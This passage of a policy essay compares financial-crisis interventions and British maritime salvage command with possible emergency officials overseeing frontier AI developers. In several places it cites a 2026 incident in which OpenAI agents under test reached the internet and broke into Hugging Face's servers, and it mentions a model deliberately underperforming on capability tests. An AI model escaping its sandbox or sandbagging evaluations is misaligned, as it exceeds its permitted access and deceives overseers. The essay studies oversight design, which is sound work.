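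Greenspan compared the LTCM meeting to one in 1907, when the banker J.P. Morgan gathered his rivals in his library to stop a panic. So the convener doesn't have to be an official. But Morgan had his own business to protect, while the New York Fed had no money in LTCM and could speak for people who were not creditors. McDonough said the creditors' losses would not have justified his involvement. He was worried about investors who had never dealt with the fund and businesses that would have to pay more to borrow.

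The officials did less well before the crisis. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that several regulators each had some information about the fund, but none thought theirs was important enough to share. OpenAI's teams made a similar mistake with the warnings they had in 2026.

### The Lehman weekend, September 2008

Ten years later the New York Fed tried the same approach with Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that was running out of lenders. Its task was harder this time because in March 2008 it had lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy another investment bank, Bear Stearns, which gave other banks reason to expect public money.

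Anton Valukas investigated Lehman's collapse for the bankruptcy court and obtained the New York Fed's draft plan of 10 September (*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, 2010). Under the plan, the banks would get at most two hours' notice of a meeting, to prevent leaks. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson would tell them that the government was willing to let Lehman fail, and they would have until markets opened in Asia on Sunday night to find a solution. Officials would secretly set a limit on what the Fed might lend. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, confirmed that the public line of "no government money" was a bargaining strategy.

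Twelve chief executives came to the New York Fed on the evening of Friday 12 September, and Paulson told them that "not one penny" would come from the government. Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought most of them took this for a negotiating position. The executives also worried about subsidising a competitor's purchase, but by the end of the weekend they had agreed to provide at least $20 billion so that the British bank Barclays could buy Lehman without its worst assets.

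The deal failed over a guarantee that these banks could not provide. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's outstanding trades, but British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote on this first, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Baxter called it "shocking" that a guarantee had sunk the deal, while the regulator said it had to protect Britain's financial system from the risk. Each was serving the public of a different country. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September.

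The New York Fed therefore failed even though it had persuaded everyone at its meeting, because a regulator in London could block the deal. Its president, Timothy Geithner, had told the head of the British regulator about the meeting the day before it began, but Baxter said the New York Fed did not learn of the guarantee problem until late on Sunday. An official handling an AI emergency could easily face the same difficulty if the model was running in data centres abroad.

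Officials also lacked information they could have sought earlier. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, they realised in August that they knew too little about Lehman's derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. They were reluctant to ask for the contracts for fear of alarming the market. A resident supervisor who asks for documents every week has less of this problem, because one more request doesn't signal a crisis.

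It is still unclear whether the officials could have saved Lehman themselves. They said that the Fed could lend only against good collateral and that Lehman did not have enough. The economist Laurence Ball argues that the Fed had the authority to rescue Lehman and held back for other reasons. If he is right, the officials had more power than they admitted when they left the outcome to the banks and Barclays.

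### Bank of America and Merrill Lynch, December 2008

After Lehman failed, Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion, and officials stopped relying on persuasion alone. On 13 October Paulson called nine bank chiefs to Washington and asked them to accept a combined $125 billion of government capital. His draft talking points included a warning that their regulators would require them to take the money if they declined. The meeting began at 3 p.m., and all nine had signed by 6.25 p.m., according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America*, an audit by the bailout programme's inspector general (SIGTARP).

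Two months later the officials put much more pressure on one of the nine. Bank of America had agreed in September to buy Merrill Lynch, and the bank's shareholders approved the purchase on 5 December. On 14 December its chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, learned that Merrill's projected loss for the quarter had grown from $9 billion to $12 billion in about a week. The contract let the bank withdraw if Merrill's condition had materially worsened. On 17 December Lewis told Paulson and the Fed chairman, Ben Bernanke, that he was considering withdrawing.

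Officials urged Bank of America's chief executive not to withdraw from the purchase of Merrill Lynch. Bernanke (2009), in *Acquisition of Merrill Lynch by Bank of America*, gave Congress three reasons. Withdrawing might set off a wider crisis. It would also make investors doubt the judgement of a management that had praised the deal for three months. Finally, the bank would probably lose in court, because the Fed's lawyers thought the contract clause allowing withdrawal did not apply.

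Lewis called again on 21 December and said he still wanted to abandon the purchase. Paulson replied that if the bank did, the government could remove its managers and directors. Lewis backed down, and the purchase closed on 1 January 2009. On 16 January the government announced that it would invest another $20 billion in the bank and share losses on up to $118 billion of assets. Merrill lost more than $15 billion in the fourth quarter of 2008.

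The people involved disagree about the threat. In *Bank of America*, a letter he wrote as New York's attorney general, Cuomo (2009) reported that Lewis had admitted the threat changed his mind. Paulson told Cuomo that he had made the threat at Bernanke's request, but Bernanke testified that he had not told anyone to threaten the bank. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Lewis later told Congress the threat had not been the deciding factor, though it troubled him that officials would threaten "a bank in good standing". The board's minutes also record that the threat did not influence the directors. They had an obvious reason to put this on record, because their duty was to act for shareholders rather than to protect their own jobs.

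### May an official push directors against their shareholders?

The answer depends partly on whether the shareholders would have gained from leaving. Suppose leaving would have saved them $10 billion and cost everyone else $50 billion. The directors' duty would have favoured leaving, but an official could have offered the bank $15 billion to stay, which would have left both the shareholders and the public better off. The government's aid to Bank of America worked somewhat like this, although the bank gave the government preferred shares in return for the $20 billion.

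Bernanke denied that there was a conflict, because he thought abandoning the purchase would have hurt the bank too. If he was right, the officials were giving the board good advice and should not have needed a threat. Lewis conceded that completing the purchase hurt shareholders for two or three years but thought it served them in the long run. The case is therefore an imperfect test of whether an official may override shareholders.

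The threat is harder to defend than the advice. Warning directors that a decision could bring down the financial system gives them a reason to think about the public, while telling them they will lose their jobs gives them a conflict of interest. Bank regulators can lawfully remove directors for unsafe practices, but using a contract clause probably would not have counted as one.

Secrecy made it worse, because shareholders did not learn of Merrill's extra losses until mid-January, two weeks after the deal had closed. Lewis said officials had told him not to disclose the losses. Paulson and Bernanke denied this, and SIGTARP found no evidence of such an instruction. But Paulson admitted to Cuomo that he had not told the chairman of the SEC, which is responsible for protecting investors, about the talks. Officials who push directors to accept a loss for the public's sake should at least tell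 someone who represents the people paying for it.

At an AI company, the official might be asking directors for something their duties already allow or require. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide a safety question, so an official who urged them to delay a release on safety grounds would be asking them to honour that commitment. Anthropic's directors may weigh safety against profit. An official would have a more awkward task at a developer with an ordinary corporate charter, where directors might need to give some reason why a costly delay serves shareholders' interests.

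### Splitting emergency power, March 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, officials used a power that Congress had defined in advance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can mean losses for customers with more than the insured limit of $250,000. The systemic risk exception lets it protect them anyway, but no single official can invoke it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sets out the main steps:

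1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it in writing.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the president, then determines that the normal approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the exception would reduce the harm.
3. The secretary documents the decision, and GAO reviews it afterwards.
4. The FDIC recovers any loss through a special charge on banks.

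All of the approvals came within a weekend. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March and Signature Bank on Sunday 12 March, and that Sunday the government announced it would protect all depositors at both. By April 2024 the FDIC expected this to cost $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024). GAO concluded that the decision had probably helped prevent further instability.

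Splitting a power in this way protects against abuse, but it also makes inaction more likely. Suppose each of the three bodies (the two boards and the Treasury) would approve a justified request 90 per cent of the time and an unjustified one 20 per cent of the time. If they judged independently, all three would approve

0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of justified requests

0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of unjustified requests

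In practice they share information and talk to each other, so they would agree more often than this, including when they were wrong.

That trade-off makes sense for a power to spend billions, because a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse. Halting an AI test for two days usually costs much less, so the rules might let one official approve a halt but require several bodies to agree to extend it. Bank regulators could also confer over the weekend while markets were closed. OpenAI's agents kept working through the weekend when they broke into Hugging Face, and two days of consultation would have used up most of the time available.

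### The Mythos briefing, April 2026

Financial officials have since convened bank heads over an AI model. On 7 April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. The officials briefed them on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public. On the day of the meeting, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies supervised access to the model to find and fix such flaws.

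Ovais Rehman Shah, a graduate law student at Cornell, writes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that the meeting produced no rules, public statement or written record. He argues that this left the banks in a difficult legal position. If hackers later broke into one of them, shareholders could accuse its directors of ignoring a warning, regulators could call its security or its disclosures to investors inadequate, and nobody could prove exactly what the officials had said.

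Shah wants the financial regulators and the government's cybersecurity agency to issue joint guidance with four elements:

- **When to meet:** There should be a credible assessment that a model is far better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting software flaws, and evidence that someone has used it on software that the institutions rely on. The agencies should also have decided that their usual channels are inadequate.
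- **Who attends:** The most senior executive of each institution should come in person. The list should cover at least the systemically important banks and other financial institutions, plus major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies consider exposed.
- **What officials record:** The agencies should send those attending a confidential written summary by a set deadline.
- **What happens next:** Each institution should pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and update its cyber risk assessment.

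Shah acknowledges that officials may prefer to leave no record, since courts can demand documents and later officials may feel bound by them. He answers that the banks' lawyers will write their own versions anyway, and the agencies will be unable to correct them. The Merrill Lynch affair supports him, because Lewis, Paulson and Bernanke never agreed on who had threatened what. But it also reveals a weakness in his plan to keep the summaries confidential under the bank examination privilege. Cuomo complained that the Fed had used the same privilege to withhold its side of the story from him.

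The proposal would help banks protect themselves, but it would require nothing from the AI developer. Bessent and Powell could tell the banks about Mythos because Anthropic had briefed senior federal officials privately. If a developer kept quiet about a dangerous model, Shah's guidance would give officials no way to find out, so they would have no reason to call a meeting.

### What gave the officials leverage

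| Case | Authority over the firm | Public money | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | None, though the Fed supervised some of its creditors | None | Any creditor, and two did |
| Lehman, 2008 | Shared by the SEC and, in practice, the Fed | None for the rescue, at least openly | The banks, Barclays and the British regulator |
| Nine banks, October 2008 | Full bank supervision | $125 billion | In practice, probably nobody |
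| Bank of America, December 2008 | Full bank supervision, including removal of directors | $20 billion and a planned guarantee | The bank's board, at some risk to itself |

Public money gave officials powerful leverage and access to information. An SEC official told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the Fed had become the investment banks' main regulator in practice because it was the one able to lend to them. No central bank stands ready to lend to frontier AI developers in this way. Developers also don't need anything like a bank charter to train a model, so officials can't threaten to revoke one.

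Governments have some statutory powers over AI companies, but these are scattered. Two attorneys general can take OpenAI to court, the European Commission can fine developers, and the US government can act on national security grounds. An official who called the companies together would need to know which of these powers the government was prepared to use.

Long-standing relationships with the companies would be the easiest form of leverage for an official to build. LTCM's partners phoned McDonough about their problems in early September 1998, although he did not regulate them, because people in the markets regularly spoke to the New York Fed. An AI official could start calling AI companies regularly without a new law. At present, the outsiders who know Anthropic and OpenAI best are private assessors such as METR, which can't speak for the government.

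The 1998 rescue also succeeded because the creditors would have lost money if they had done nothing. But when an AI developer discovers a danger, its rivals may gain if it stops. The developers might all prefer a joint pause to a race, and Anthropic seems willing to slow down only if the whole industry does. A convener can help with this kind of problem, since each company could promise to pause if the others did.

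A pause in AI training would be harder to arrange than the LTCM rescue. The rescue went ahead despite two refusals, but a pause might fail if even one company close to the frontier refused. The creditors could also see whether everyone had paid, whereas a developer would need to let someone check that it had stopped training. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products might also be illegal under competition law, even if an official had suggested it.

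### Would an AI company's financial failure help?

A developer that was running out of money would be much easier to influence, as would its backers. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes how such a failure could spread. Chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which use the money to buy chips and computing power from them, so trouble at one company could quickly reach the others. If AI spending collapsed, the damage could extend to pension funds, insurers and banks. Officials would then have a reason to gather the developer's investors and suppliers, much as the New York Fed gathered LTCM's creditors.

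Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, but says that if the government did help them, the public should get something in return, such as shares. The government could instead ask for a veto over dangerous releases or a permanent observer, neither of which would give it a stake in the company's profits.

This leverage would have serious limits. The investors and suppliers would come to the meeting to protect their money, and might sell the company's models to the highest bidder. Someone would have to ask who would control the models after a sale and whether the staff who monitored them would keep their jobs. A public representative could raise these questions, but would also depend on the people who had run the company. LTCM's creditors left its original owners a tenth of the fund partly to keep its managers, because nobody else understood the trades well enough to unwind them. The rescuers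 of a failed AI developer would depend on its engineers in a similar way.

The government's bargaining position might also be weak. Officials can demand a lot from a company only if they are willing to let it fail, and after Lehman they were unwilling to let Bank of America fail. An AI developer could expect the same treatment if the economy or the military depended on it. Greenspan acknowledged that even the indirect help given to LTCM might encourage other firms to take more risks, and a rescue could have the same effect on AI companies.

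Most importantly, a company may be dangerous while it is rich and doesn't need a rescue. In July 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and was not seeking a rescue. A government could try to solve this problem by offering emergency credit in advance, in return for a representative with agreed powers from the start. A struggling developer might accept, but one as rich as Anthropic would have little reason to.

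## Officials who take command in an emergency at sea

Shipowners in British waters cannot refuse a public official's involvement in their emergencies. Since 1999 the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention, or SOSREP, has overseen the rescue of damaged ships that threaten safety or could cause serious pollution. The official normally leaves the work to private companies but can overrule all of them without a minister's approval. This is the closest working model for a public representative with the power to give orders.

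### The Sea Empress, February 1996

Shortly after 8 p.m. on 15 February 1996, the tanker *Sea Empress* hit rocks at the entrance to the Welsh port of Milford Haven. The British government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) blamed the pilot for the grounding, but that first impact spilled only about 2,500 tonnes of crude oil. Over the next six days, the rescuers repeatedly lost control of the ship, which ran aground several more times. It spilled 71,800 tonnes in total, about 97 per cent of it during the rescue attempt.

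Nobody clearly ran the rescue. The harbour master believed he was in charge unless the government formally intervened, and the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found that the port's emergency plans did not mention the national plan. The commander of the government's pollution unit stayed in Southampton, and some of his technical staff broke off to brief the media. The team on shore grew too large to keep up with events. The salvors, the companies that rescue damaged ships, needed to change their plans faster than officials could approve them.

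The coastal clean-up cost £60 million, according to BBC News' *Salvage supremo to take charge* (1999). Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, reviewed the rescue for the government and called it "control by committee". He recommended giving one expert the authority to take over. The government agreed and appointed the first SOSREP on 4 October 1999 (Hansard, 2002).

MAIB found that the government had powers to intervene in the Sea Empress salvage but never invoked them, although officials seem to have used the possibility of intervention to influence the salvors. MAIB thought formal intervention would have been inappropriate, because reputable salvors were working hard in difficult conditions. HM Coastguard's *Marking 30 years since the Sea Empress oil spill* gives a different account, in which no single body had the legal authority to overrule the salvors on environmental grounds.

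Better leadership might not have been enough either. MAIB thought the accident escalated mainly because the rescuers did not fully understand the tidal streams around the ship. A single commander who understood the streams no better could have made the same mistakes more quickly.

### Why the parties pull in different directions

Everyone involved with the *Sea Empress* wanted a quick and clean rescue, according to the MAIB. Conflicts of interest at sea are mostly about who pays for the rescue and who takes the risk.

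Under the traditional salvage contract, Lloyd's Open Form, a salvor starts work at once on a "no cure, no pay" basis, and the parties settle the reward afterwards. Shipowners and their insurers worry about cost and increasingly prefer to agree a price first, which takes time. Shaw (2022), in *Independent Review into the Potential for Delays in the Contracting and Engagement*, found that avoidable delays in hiring salvors were happening and seemed to be increasing. Hugh Shaw had been SOSREP for ten years, and a group of ship insurers commissioned his review. More than 80 per cent of those who answered his survey thought such delays could let an accident get much worse. But only about 39 per cent of the people he contacted replied, and salvors have a financial reason to complain, since the traditional contract tends to pay them more.

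Salvors earn their reward by saving property, so they may want to refloat a ship that would do less damage if it stayed aground. A port may not want the ship because it could sink and block the harbour, even though bringing it into sheltered water may be safest for everyone else. The Department for Transport's notes on the *Marine Safety Act 2003* mention at least one case in which rescuers urgently needed a berth or similar facilities and could not get permission to use them. Parliament followed another of Donaldson's recommendations and gave the government power to require access to land, berths and jetties.

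### From watching a rescue to taking it over

*The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2024) describes how the SOSREP's powers increase in steps.

| Step | What the SOSREP does | Nearest of the five powers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Follows the rescue and checks that the salvor has the people, skill and equipment for it | Observe |
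| Approve | Accepts the salvor's plan, openly or by letting it go ahead | Veto |
| Warn | Tells an owner who has not hired a salvor that the state may step in | Speak, with a threat of command |
| Direct | Orders someone to do something or to stop | Command |
| Take control | Has someone else run the ship, or has it sunk | Command |

Stephan Hennig, who has held the post since 2018, told James Gill of the Lloyd's Register Foundation that he deals with between 40 and 70 incidents a year. Many begin with an ordinary problem, such as an engine repair that is taking too long. In a serious case he forms a small Salvage Control Unit, usually with one person from each party directly involved in the rescue. The companies propose what to do, and he makes the final decision.

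Donaldson argued that an official who watches a plan and takes no action has in effect approved it and shares responsibility for it. Under this demanding standard, a SOSREP who kept quiet about a bad plan would have to answer for it, whereas the New York Fed examiners who only gently raised their doubts about a Goldman Sachs deal could still regard the deal as the bank's decision.

Schedule 3A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995* contains the formal powers. The minister, or the SOSREP acting for the minister, may give a direction after an accident if they believe that the accident has created a risk to safety or of pollution, and that the direction is necessary to reduce that risk. They can give it to the owner, captain, pilot, salvor or harbour master, among others. Under a separate power, they can have a ship moved or kept where it is even if there has been no accident.

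Anyone who disobeys a direction commits an offence and can be fined, unless they tried as hard as they could to comply or reasonably believed that complying would seriously endanger life. If a direction has failed or probably would fail, the government can take action itself, such as putting someone else in control of the ship or destroying it.

The law also protects the companies. The government must withdraw a direction that is no longer necessary and consider any objections from the person who received it. If an intervention was not reasonably necessary, or did damage that its purpose could not justify, the government must compensate anyone who suffered a loss as a result.

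These powers may also make rescues more expensive. Bays, in *UK SOSREP proves successful*, believes government intervention has helped raise the cost of salvage, but says the SOSREP may lower costs indirectly by preventing pollution.

### How the office keeps ministers out

The statute gives all of these powers to a minister, who delegates them to the SOSREP. Under the national plan, the SOSREP can then make urgent decisions "without recourse to higher authority". An earlier version, *The National Contingency Plan* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2014), stated more bluntly that the government's central crisis committees had no power to interfere in an operation the SOSREP controlled.

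A team at the Department for Transport briefs ministers and passes on their questions, but takes no part in operational decisions. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency employs the SOSREP, but Ashfords' *Secretary of State’s power to give safety directions* (2025) explains that the SOSREP acts as a non-departmental officer of the Crown when using the minister's powers. Hennig described his role in an incident as "detached from all of government".

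This independence has a fairly weak legal basis. Schedule 3A does not mention the SOSREP, so a minister who disliked the official's decisions could presumably take the powers back. The arrangement probably survives partly because ministers have little to gain from deciding themselves where to beach a sinking ship.

### The MSC Napoli, January 2007

On 18 January 2007 a storm in the English Channel cracked the hull of the *MSC Napoli*, a container ship bound for South Africa. Helicopters rescued the 26 crew. The Environment Agency's *10 years since grounding of MSC Napoli* (2017) says that the winds made it impossible to shelter the ship along the French coast, so the French government asked Britain to let it be towed across the Channel. Two emergency tugs, which the British and French governments kept ready for such cases, towed it toward Portland, a harbour in Dorset (Law and Kelly).

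Early on 20 January the cracks on both sides worsened and the stern began to settle lower. *The UK Response to the Napoli Incident* records that officials realised the ship would not reach Portland and looked for shallow water instead. That day the SOSREP had the ship, which was carrying 2,318 containers, run aground off Branscombe in Devon, on a World Heritage coast. Marine Link's *Report on Napoli Beaching Incident* (2008) says there was little time to consult anyone. Hennig, who was not yet SOSREP, later described the choice as either letting the ship break up in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes or putting it where rescuers had some control.

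Salvors emptied the fuel tanks within eight weeks and lifted the last container from the flooded holds on 18 May. They then split the wreck with explosives, towed the bow to Belfast for recycling and dismantled the stern where it lay, according to ITOPF's *MSC NAPOLI, United Kingdom, 2007*.

On land the response went less well. Containers washed up at Branscombe, and crowds came to carry off the cargo. Devon County Council commissioned an inquiry from Professor Ian Mercer, who criticised the lack of communication and clarity in the initial response (Sidmouth Herald's *Devon County Council commissioned an inquiry into the ‘unprecedented’ incident*). His committee also found that the floating oil barriers were inadequate for predictable weather. The council had spent £44,000 on the clean-up and the police more than £320,000, according to a story archived by News Sniffer, and Mercer wanted the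 government to reimburse such costs. One official had moved the danger to a place where residents had little say in the decision and local services then had to pay.

Even so, Mercer wanted a second SOSREP on land, with the same powers, rather than a weaker SOSREP at sea. Midweek Herald's *Council backs Napoli recommendation* reported that the local district council agreed. The SOSREP has no responsibility for cleaning up, at sea or on shore, so the clear line of command had not extended to the shore.

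Hennig told HM Coastguard that nobody was happy about the beaching at the time but that almost everyone later agreed with it. He is the current SOSREP, so he is not neutral, and nobody can know what would have happened to the ship otherwise. But ITOPF, a shipping industry body that advises on spills, also considered the decision key to the response's success.

### Deepwater Horizon: command without the equipment

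American law also puts an official, the federal on-scene coordinator, in charge of the response to a large oil spill. During the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, that official depended heavily on BP, the company responsible. An explosion on 20 April destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP, and oil flowed from the well on the seabed until 15 July. By then about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels had joined the response, according to *Decision-making within the Unified Command*.

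The Coast Guard set up a joint command on 23 April. IADC's *Unified Command* lists BP as a member of the command, alongside federal and state officials. Admiral Thad Allen led the national effort. The presidential commission that investigated the spill found that his staff mainly handled politicians and the media so that others could work on the response (quoted in Grist, 2010). This was a less formal way of keeping politics out of operations than the British one. The commission also found that the on-scene coordinator aimed to coordinate operations rather than direct all of them.

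Allen could still give orders. He wrote in his report, held by the National Response Team, that he issued 17 directives to BP aimed at stopping the flow. He acknowledged that BP and its contractors carried out many of the government's orders without direct supervision. The companies had the equipment and engineers for work on a deep-sea well.

Officials had to approve BP's attempts to contain the leak, which formally gave them a veto over every step. Reviewers in Houston looked for hazards, regional managers at the Minerals Management Service checked the procedures, and the on-scene coordinator, a Coast Guard admiral, gave the final approval (Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*).

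Its value depended on what the reviewers knew. The service was the main federal source of expertise on controlling the well, but the commission found that it had lacked the resources and technical knowledge to regulate offshore drilling properly. It also had a conflict of interest because it collected the government's revenue from the wells whose safety it regulated. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission thought this had given the service an incentive to promote drilling "from birth". A government that owned shares in an AI developer while overseeing its safety would have a similar conflict.

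### Would emergency command work at an AI company?

Both offices deal with oil and ships, and the comparison with AI companies is my own. Some of the differences make an AI official's job easier. Stopping an AI test usually leaves things much as they were, but there is no equivalent for a sinking ship, so the SOSREP has to choose between bad options and needs to know a lot about hulls, weather and tides.

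Suppose a two-day halt costs a developer $20 million and the feared harm is $50 billion. The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than

$20 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points

An official could reasonably order a halt based on a serious suspicion, but not every week, because 50 such halts would cost $1 billion. Deciding when a test can safely restart takes more knowledge than stopping it. Stopping is riskier once hospitals or banks rely on a model, because switching it off could hurt people.

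A ship is also in one place, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but the model was probably still running on computers that OpenAI controlled. If so, an order to shut it down would have stopped the attack. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, no order to the developer can recall them, so emergency command would be useful mainly before then.

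The SOSREP cannot direct a foreign ship that is passing through British waters unless an accident has created a risk of pollution. An AI official would have even less control over a data centre abroad. The official would need agreements with other governments before an emergency, much as Britain and France already had tugs standing by.

The largest difference is that AI has no established salvage industry. The SOSREP can threaten to put someone else in charge of a ship because competent companies exist to do the work. Even those companies struggle without the people who know the ship. The *Sea Empress* salvors, for example, had trouble running its generators without the crew. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, could not have taken over OpenAI's systems.

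Deepwater Horizon is therefore the better guide to what command would mean at an AI company. The official could order a stop or refuse a restart, but OpenAI's own engineers would have to carry out anything more complicated. Rival developers also have the skills to help, as other oil companies helped BP when it asked. A government could arrange in advance for AI companies to lend each other engineers, but the companies would worry about their secrets. The government would also need its own experts, because without them its approval would mean as little as the Minerals Management Service's did.

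Several parts of the SOSREP's job could apply to AI companies. The company can propose a plan and do the work while one named official has the final say. The official can start by watching and intervene only when necessary. Compensation for unreasonable orders would give a developer some protection, though the possible bill for delaying a major release might make an official timid.

Donaldson's rule about silence would be especially useful. Under it, an official who knew about OpenAI's July 2026 outage and let the tests restart would have shared responsibility for that decision, and so would have had a strong reason to ask what caused the outage. Hennig begins every incident by asking what the worst possible outcome is and how to prevent it, and an AI official could do the same.

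Politicians would be harder to keep out of an AI crisis. A president may care a great deal about a delay to a model that the armed forces want or that investors are waiting for. An AI official would therefore need stronger legal protection than the SOSREP, whose independence rests largely on delegation and custom.

The SOSREP's powers exist to reduce physical danger, so they would not have settled the fight over Sam Altman in 2023. Shaw thought the state should stay out of the parties' financial discussions but make sure they hire a salvor in time. An official with similar powers at OpenAI could have protected the safety staff's work during the dispute, but should have had no role in choosing the chief executive.

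The SOSREP also gets a lot of practice from dozens of real incidents each year and a full national exercise every 18 months. An AI official might go years without a serious emergency, and so would have to rely much more on exercises, preferably with the engineers who would carry out the orders.

This works only if someone calls the official in time. Offshore oil operators in Britain must phone in a spill of more than one tonne within an hour, while California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Hennig also gets calls directly from salvors and insurers who know of a problem before the coastguard does, and assessors embedded at an AI company could alert an official in the same way. But an emergency may be harder to recognize at an AI company than on a ship, where the crew can tell when the engine has stopped. OpenAI's staff, for example, misread the June alert.

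## When the representative steps in and what they weigh

An official cannot act on an emergency nobody has reported to them, so designing the office starts with its triggers, the predefined events that activate its powers. These need to occur early enough for the official to help prevent injuries, but they can't be so broad that every odd log entry counts, or the official would be at the company constantly.

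### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What existing rules capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A critical safety incident | California, New York and the EU all set reporting deadlines | Most definitions require harm, and the company has to notice it |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | Developers must publish how they set thresholds, but California requires no immediate report when a model crosses one | The company usually does the measuring |
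| Loss or theft of model weights | California counts it only if someone dies or is hurt; the EU allows five days for serious security breaches | No order can recall the copies |
| Sudden removal of the company's leaders | Nothing | The quarrel may have nothing to do with safety |
| A request from the company, an assessor or an employee | California accepts reports from the public and from some employees | The person asking may be mistaken or have a grudge |

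A chief executive's dismissal is the easiest of these events to recognise, but it is weak evidence of danger. It might justify sending the official in to ask for the reasons and banning the company for a few days from switching off safeguards or dismissing safety staff, but it would not justify a veto over the dismissal.

Stolen model weights are clearly dangerous, but halting work at the company after the theft achieves little. The representative would do more good by warning banks, hospitals and other governments about what the thieves could do with the model.

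Capability thresholds can give the most warning, because a company can test a model before anyone relies on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to the rules that stop trading when share prices fall too fast, which exchanges write while markets are calm. Under a Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on its development or release. However, a model could deliberately do badly on the tests and stay below both lines.

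A request depends on someone's judgement rather than a definition, so it can cover a danger that nobody thought to list. That judgement may also be wrong, so a request should give the official access to the evidence but should not be enough on its own for an order to stop.

### What the reporting laws miss

California's SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours once the developer learns that someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The urgent report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, such as the police, so a representative might never see it unless the law named their office.

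Other places allow less time. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), New York's law allows 72 hours. The paper also describes the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for three days, so a five-day deadline could have expired after they had left, even if OpenAI had known about them from the first hour.

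The definitions are a bigger problem than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical incident on its own only if it causes death or injury. If thieves copied a model and nobody had been hurt yet, the theft alone would not require a report.

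California officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the rules to go beyond reporting (Fortune (2026)), and its proposal dealt with monitoring models during training and evaluation (Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had little to lose by asking, since it had already disclosed the break-in and large companies can absorb the fixed costs of oversight more easily than small rivals, but it was still asking for something the law lacked.

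SB 53 gives officials some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must review incident reports from developers and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reporting rules give it no power to stop anything. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California faces in carrying out the law. That choice matters a lot in an emergency, because a report that arrives overnight is useful only if someone is on duty to read it.

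*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of an incident that would work better as a trigger. Before using a powerful model internally, a company would write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in that setting. Anything that disproved the argument or weakened one of its claims would count as an incident.

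In a safety case for its hacking tests, OpenAI would presumably have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet. Staff saw agents reach it in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had an incident to report then, without anyone having to judge how serious it was. A company could get around the rule by making claims too vague for any event to contradict, so someone outside the company should approve the safety case first.

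### Who makes the decision

A representative also needs an identifiable decision to take part in. Companies often have a formal process for releasing a model to the public, but their process for starting to use it internally may be much less formal. Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to fill this gap. An internal team would test each new model and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company could use the model, who could have access to it and for what purposes.

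The company could appoint independent experts to the board. Once models raised national security concerns, government agency staff could replace them, or the experts could stay while an agency received the board's information and could "vet and veto certain decisions". Either version would involve officials before a model went into internal use, earlier than most release rules would.

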